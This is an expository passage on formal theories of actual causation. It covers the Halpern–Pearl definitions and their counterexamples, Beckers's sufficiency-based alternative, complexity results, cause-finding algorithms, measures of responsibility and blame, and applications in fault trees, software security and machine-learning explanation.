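Rosenberg and Glymour's own counterexample concerns a gang leader who orders his gang to join him in murdering an enemy. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have killed the enemy. With a single henchman, the equations are HS = GS and ED = GS or HS, where GS is the leader's shot, HS the henchman's shot and ED the enemy's death.

The leader's shot is a but-for cause, since without it nobody would have fired. The henchman's shot is a cause under the original and updated versions, because the victim's death depends on it in the contingency where the leader does not shoot. Under the modified version, the henchman's shot is not even part of a cause. It is not a cause by itself, because the leader shoots whatever the henchman does, and the pair of shots is not minimal, because changing the leader's shot is enough to save the victim. If the henchman had acted independently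 instead of obeying the leader, each shot would have been part of a cause under the modified version.

Rosenberg and Glymour call the verdict that the henchman's shot is not a cause morally intolerable, because they assume that responsibility requires causation. Making the henchman's obedience merely probable does not change the verdict, since on Halpern's account of probabilistic cases the probability that the shot is a cause remains zero. They report that Halpern endorsed the verdict in personal communication, but they say this about the bare equations, before telling the story of the gang. They also grant that the verdict suits machines. If one faulty component forces a second to misbehave, and either would ruin the output, an engineer wants to replace the first.

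A defender could question the model instead. The two calculations that follow are not in Halpern's 2015 paper or the review. The first uses the device Halpern used to turn the lightning from part of a cause into a cause. It adds variables for a death by the leader's fire alone, by the henchman's fire alone and by both, and the enemy dies if any of the three is 1. Both men's fire killed him, so "leader alone" is 0. If we hold that variable at 0 and stop the henchman from shooting, none of the three variables is 1 and the enemy lives. The henchman's shot is therefore a cause by itself. But the witness is peculiar, because only the leader fires in it and the enemy survives.

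The second calculation does not require such a world. The story includes both an order and the leader's shot, but the model represents them with one variable. Let O stand for the order, with GS = O and HS = O. The order is then a but-for cause of the death. Stopping either shot alone changes nothing, but stopping both saves the victim, so the two shots together are also a cause, and the henchman's shot is part of it. This result matches the moral intuition and has a better basis in the story. However, whether the henchman's shot counts as part of a cause now depends on whether the modeller uses one variable or two for the leader's actions, which will not reassure anyone who already objected to the switch.

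### Causes as necessary parts of sufficient sets

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, argues that revising definitions to handle counterexamples cannot produce agreement by itself, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions. Beckers returns to an idea that Pearl endorsed in 2000 and later abandoned, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Combining six notions of sufficiency with two of necessity yields twelve definitions, which reduce to six because one is impossible to satisfy and several are equivalent. Beckers proves that one of the six is equivalent to the modified version, whereas the original and updated versions match none of them.

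The modified version corresponds to a weak kind of sufficiency. The cause and the frozen variables need only yield the effect in the actual context, with everything else following its equations. Beckers prefers a stronger kind. Besides AC1 and AC3, the preferred definition requires some set W of other variables, at their actual values, such that:

- X = x and W together guarantee the effect through a network of variables that keep their actual values, whatever values the variables outside the network and W take.
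- For some alternative value x′, X = x′ and W do not guarantee the effect through that network or any part of it.

The two definitions give different verdicts on the gang example. The henchman's shot guarantees the death whether or not the leader shoots. If the henchman does not shoot, nothing guarantees the death, because W can be empty, which leaves the leader's shot free to vary. The henchman's shot is therefore a cause on Beckers's definition. The modified version never lets the leader's shot vary in this way.

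A variant of the prisoner example supports the same conclusion. A loads B's gun, and this time B shoots it, and C shoots his own. If B and C act independently, loading the gun is a cause under the updated version and part of a cause under the modified one. If B shoots only because C does, loading the gun is neither a cause nor part of one under either version. On Beckers's definition, loading the gun is a cause whenever B fires it, which seems more consistent.

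Still, Beckers's definition does not solve two of the earlier problems. It counts the antidote as a cause because the antidote guarantees survival by itself. Any definition that uses only equations and makes the lightning a cause must also count the antidote as one. And a short calculation shows that the flip of the switch is a cause when the model has separate track variables, but not when it has only one. The idea of necessity and sufficiency narrows the options, but Beckers still relies on intuitions about examples, mostly Halpern and Pearl's own, to choose among the twelve definitions.

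### Rival accounts and doubts about a single definition

Other philosophers want to replace the counterfactual test. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, argue that their analysis fits causal judgments better than Halpern's definitions do, and they regard Gallow's theory as their strongest competitor. In a 2025 paper they ask what they call a factual question, which is whether the effect follows if we start from a state that leaves open whether the cause and the effect occurred and then suppose that the cause did occur.

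In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) replies that Andreas and Günther's definition is the latest of seven they have proposed, and proves that it is equivalent to one of their earlier ones. Beckers also proves that it is equivalent to a definition that depends on what would have happened without the cause. If so, the contrast with counterfactual accounts cannot be a reason to prefer Andreas and Günther's definition.

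Beckers's other complaint concerns the switch. A similar case is that of a trainee assassin who shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot is clearly a cause, but if the model omits the supervisor's readiness, its equations are the same as those of the switch with separate track variables. Andreas and Günther distinguished the two cases by their structure in earlier papers, but in recent ones they appeal to whether the backup is deviant, a condition much like normality. Beckers answers with a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. Since the supervisor's readiness is morally proper, the recent accounts imply that the trainee did not cause the patient's survival. Beckers concludes that intuitions are poor evidence for a definition when their own proponents have revised them, and adds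 that many standard examples have no agreed verdict.

Some doubt that there is one right definition. Hall, who supplied the bottle and switch examples, argued in 2004 that there are two concepts of causation: dependence, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and production, in which the cause brings the effect about. Halpern made a weaker claim when he introduced the modified version. He wrote that he knew of no convincing way to show that any definition was the right one, and that the most one could hope to show was that a definition was useful.

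## Computing actual causes and using them in AI

The bottle model has only five variables, so the causes of the shattering can be worked out by hand, but larger models soon become unmanageable. Testing a single event under the modified version may require trying to freeze every combination of the other variables, and thirty variables have more than a billion combinations. The original and updated versions allow even more contingencies, since they can set a variable to a value it never had. They also include AC2(b), which requires that the effect still occur whichever subset of the remaining variables is reset.

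### The complexity of checking a cause

Computer scientists measure this kind of difficulty by how fast the worst-case running time grows with the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in co-NP if every "no" answer has such a proof. The hardest problems in a class are called complete for that class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem.

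Under the modified version, a witness (the frozen variables and the alternative value of the candidate cause) is a short proof that AC2 holds. A computer can check it by solving the equations once to see whether the effect disappears, so AC2 is in NP. AC3 is in co-NP, because a smaller set that also satisfies AC2 proves that the candidate is not minimal.

A witness is less helpful under the older versions, because one must still check AC2(b) for exponentially many subsets. The condition has the form "there is a contingency such that, for every subset, the effect still occurs". Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᴾ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes that begins with NP and co-NP. Its counterpart Π₂ᴾ contains the problems of the form "for every … there is …".

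| Version | AC2 | AC3 | Whole check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | automatic | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | co-NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

A D₁ᴾ problem combines an NP question with a co-NP question. For example, deciding whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly k members requires checking that a group of k exists and that no larger one does. D₂ᴾ combines questions from the second level in the same way. Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved the result for the original version, and Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved the one for the updated version. Halpern proved the one for the modified version and counted its lower complexity among its advantages. If the candidate is a single event, AC3 holds automatically and the modified check is NP-complete. *Actual causality in fault trees* points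 out that the original check is also NP-complete when every variable has only two values.

To show that the modified AC2 is as hard as anything in NP, Halpern translated the satisfiability problem into a question about causes. Satisfiability is the standard NP-complete problem: given a logical formula φ with variables X₁ to Xₙ, can one choose true or false for each variable so that φ comes out true? The causal model adds two variables, X₀ and Y:

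- X₀ takes its value from the context, which is 0
- Xᵢ = X₀, for each i from 1 to n
- Y = X₀ and φ

Every variable is 0 in this context. To test whether X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1, which turns every other Xᵢ to 1 except those frozen at 0. Each contingency thus corresponds to one way of assigning true and false, and Y becomes 1 only if that assignment makes φ true. If φ is "X₁ and not X₂", for example, freezing X₂ at 0 makes Y 1, so X₀ = 0 is a cause. If φ is "X₁ and not X₁", no contingency makes Y 1, so X₀ = 0 is not a cause. A fast method for finding causes would therefore also be a fast method for satisfiability, and hence for every problem in NP.

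A similar construction for AC3 adds a spare variable that must stay at 0 for Y to become 1, and takes the set of all variables except Y as the candidate cause. If some assignment makes φ true, the spare variable is superfluous, so the candidate is not minimal and fails AC3.

### Search algorithms

These results concern checking a proposed cause. Finding causes is a further task, and for years the literature offered little beyond trying every possibility. In 2020 Ibrahim and Pretschner translated the modified version's conditions into integer linear programming, where a solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities and minimize some quantity, in this case the size of the cause. Their method returns one smallest cause and requires two-valued variables and fully known equations.

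Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, gave up exactness to handle more kinds of model. Their basic algorithm is a beam search, which extends only a limited number of promising candidates at each step. It can work without the model's equations if it has a way to test whether a given intervention prevents the effect, such as a simulator or an experiment on a physical system, and a rule that estimates how close an intervention comes to preventing it. Someone has to design that rule for each problem, which Reyd and colleagues acknowledge is a significant requirement.

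They added two refinements. The first uses the model's structure to split the search into smaller searches, and they proved that splitting an exact search this way would lose no causes. The second, for models that involve chance, takes more samples for interventions whose results are still uncertain. The algorithms run in polynomial time and are designed to find every cause, but they can miss some. In tests on small random models, the basic search sometimes outperformed the split search when the causes were single events.

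In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), Woydt, Kersting and colleagues presented the first procedure proven to list every actual cause under the modified version and nothing else. The procedure, TrAC, works backward from the effect. For the bottle, it starts from the opposite outcome, an intact bottle (BS = 0), and uses the equations to list the combinations of values compatible with that outcome. The list depends on which variables one intervenes on, because intervening on a variable removes its equation. To test a candidate cause, TrAC looks for a listed combination that matches the actual context and the actual values of the frozen variables. This avoids trying the candidate's alternative values one at a time.

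TrAC also generates the sets of variables worth testing. Beginning with the effect, it repeatedly keeps a variable, drops it or replaces it with the variables in its equation. From BS it reaches the set {SH, BH}, and by replacing SH it reaches {ST, BH}. It then tries each way of dividing a set into a candidate cause and frozen variables:

- {ST, BH}, with BH frozen: the list contains a combination in which BH has its actual value of 0 and Suzy does not throw. Her throw passes.
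- {ST, BT}, with BT frozen: the bottle is intact only if neither child throws, but Billy actually threw. Suzy's throw fails this particular test.
- {ST, BT}, with nothing frozen: the pair passes, but TrAC discards it because Suzy's throw alone has already passed.

The final output is Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit, each a cause by itself.

In the worst case the number of tests grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables upstream of the effect, because each variable can be in the candidate, in the frozen set or in neither. Woydt and colleagues ran TrAC on 390 random models with 3 to 15 two-valued variables. In models with at least ten variables and medium or high connection density, shortcuts that do not affect the result eliminated over 97% of the sets on average. With 15 variables, the mean running time was 0.3 seconds for sparse models, 18 seconds for medium ones and almost 13 minutes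 for dense ones. TrAC was typically more than ten times as fast as brute force. The solver-based and approximate methods were faster still, but their task is easier because they need not find everything.

TrAC reaches its memory limit before running time becomes the obstacle. It exceeded the test machine's 32 gigabytes at 16 variables, and each further two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations, so doubling the memory allows about one more variable. Livengood's election, with 19 voters and a result, would be too large to store this way. Woydt and colleagues also describe a compact version that records each variable's possible values separately. It can rule out candidate causes but cannot confirm them by itself, because values that are possible separately may be impossible together.

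### Responsibility and blame

The full list is useful partly because several measures build on it. All three versions of the definition treat causation as all or nothing, so a vote in a landslide and a vote in a close election can both be causes. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced a degree of responsibility to distinguish such cases. An event that is not a cause has degree 0, and a cause has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables whose values one must change before the effect depends on that cause.

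*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) illustrates the measure with eleven voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has responsibility 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one voter's switch would change the result, so k = 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. In the forest fire, the lightning has responsibility 1 if both it and the match were needed, and 1/2 if either would have sufficed.

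This measure counts changes from the actual values, which the modified version does not allow in a contingency. For that version, the degree is 1/(k + m), where k is the number of events in the cause and m is the number of frozen variables. Each voter in the 11–0 vote still has degree 1/6, because any six voters together form a cause. Suzy's throw has degree 1/2, because it is a single event and one variable, Billy's miss, must be frozen.

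Halpern calls the 2004 measure of responsibility naive, and weighted voting illustrates the problem. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both back Mr. B. If each voter must cast all their votes for the same candidate, the smaller voter is not a cause and has responsibility 0. If votes can be split, the larger voter could have divided theirs 4–4. The smaller voter would be decisive after that single change, so their responsibility rises to 1/2. The result would be the same with 1 vote against 1,000. Halpern considers giving variables different weights, or counting how many of the possible changes make an event decisive. Some psychological evidence supports the second idea. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado argued in 2012 that people consider the number of ways an event could have become decisive, as well as the number of changes needed.

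The definition of responsibility assumes that the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, which is the average of the agent's responsibility across possible situations, weighted by how probable the agent believed each one was before acting. Suppose that all ten members of a firing squad shoot, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but if the shooters believed each rifle was equally likely to be the loaded one, each shooter has blame 1/10.

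Blame can be assessed relative to beliefs other than the agent's actual ones. A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects has blame 0 relative to the doctor's actual beliefs. A lawyer may argue that the doctor should have read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. The blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor would then have had. The definition does not specify which beliefs a court should use.

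An agent can also be to blame for an outcome it didn't cause. In an example from Halpern's 2015 paper, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only A's dumping is a cause, because the fish would die whatever B did. But if B had thought A equally likely to dump 50 kilograms or 100, B's degree of blame would be 1/2, because its 60 kilograms would have made the difference if A had dumped only 50.

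### Where the causal model comes from

All these calculations start from a causal model, and applications differ in who or what supplies it.

Engineers often already have a causal model in the form of a fault tree. *Actual causality in fault trees* turns each of the tree's AND and OR gates into a structural equation. Its example is a lock in Utrecht that should open for migrating fish. Members of the public can watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell, and the lock operator can watch too. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to act.

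Suppose all three failures occur. Under the modified version, a cause is a smallest set of failures whose absence would have let the lock open. The two causes are the electricity failure together with the public's, and the electricity failure together with the operator's. The paper's worked example gives the public's and the operator's failures instead, but that pair does not meet the paper's condition, because the electricity failure alone would have kept the lock shut.

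Checking is also easy for fault trees under the modified version. Fault trees have no "not" gates, so repairing one component never breaks another, and freezing variables never helps. To check a set of component failures, one removes them all, sees whether the system works, and then sees whether restoring any one failure makes it fail again. This takes polynomial time, while the original and updated checks remain NP-complete even for fault trees. Another practical advantage of the modified version is that which component failures count as causes depends only on which combinations bring the system down. Under the original version, two trees that fail in the same combinations can have different causes because their intermediate gates differ.

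For software and digital circuits, the design can supply the equations. In *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022) study security requirements that compare several runs of a system. One such requirement is that runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs. When a checking program finds runs that violate the requirement, they use the modified definition to identify the inputs that caused the violation. The equations come from the system's state machine, which specifies the next state for each state and input. In one of their examples, the absence of a secret input switches on a public output. Had the input been present, the same output would have come on a step later, so the but-for test fails as it does for Suzy. Freezing the later output at its actual value identifies the absence of the secret input as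 the cause.

A controller trained by machine learning is harder to model, because its internal parameters have no obvious meaning. In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) therefore model only the controller's behaviour. They divide its possible inputs into finitely many cells, treat the controller's output in each cell as a variable, and simulate the whole system to check whether it meets its requirement. An actual cause is a set of faulty outputs, and its witness contains replacement outputs that repair the system. They tested the method on a standard benchmark in which a controller must drive an underpowered car up a hill.

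In 2024, Chockler and Halpern discussed image classifiers, where the parts of the image can serve as variables and the classifier as the equation for the label. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern published a definition of harm the same year. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than some default, so the modeller has to specify the default and the value of each outcome as well as the equations.

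A model can also come from data. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks men's credit but rejects all women without a check. Alice has bad credit and is refused a loan. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, since a man with bad credit and a woman with good credit would also be refused. But Alice never failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is the cause. SHAP, a popular method for scoring how much each input contributes to a prediction, divides the responsibility about evenly between gender and credit.

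To apply this reasoning to large models, Urbaniak and colleagues draw contingencies at random instead of searching for one that works, and average the results into a score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. In a synthetic test with cases such as preemption and overdetermination, the scores agreed with the definition in all ten comparisons. Random draws can miss a contingency that works if such contingencies are rare, and in the worst case finding one takes as much computation as a full search. The method also needs a trained probabilistic causal model, and because different mechanisms can fit the same data equally well, training may not identify the right model.
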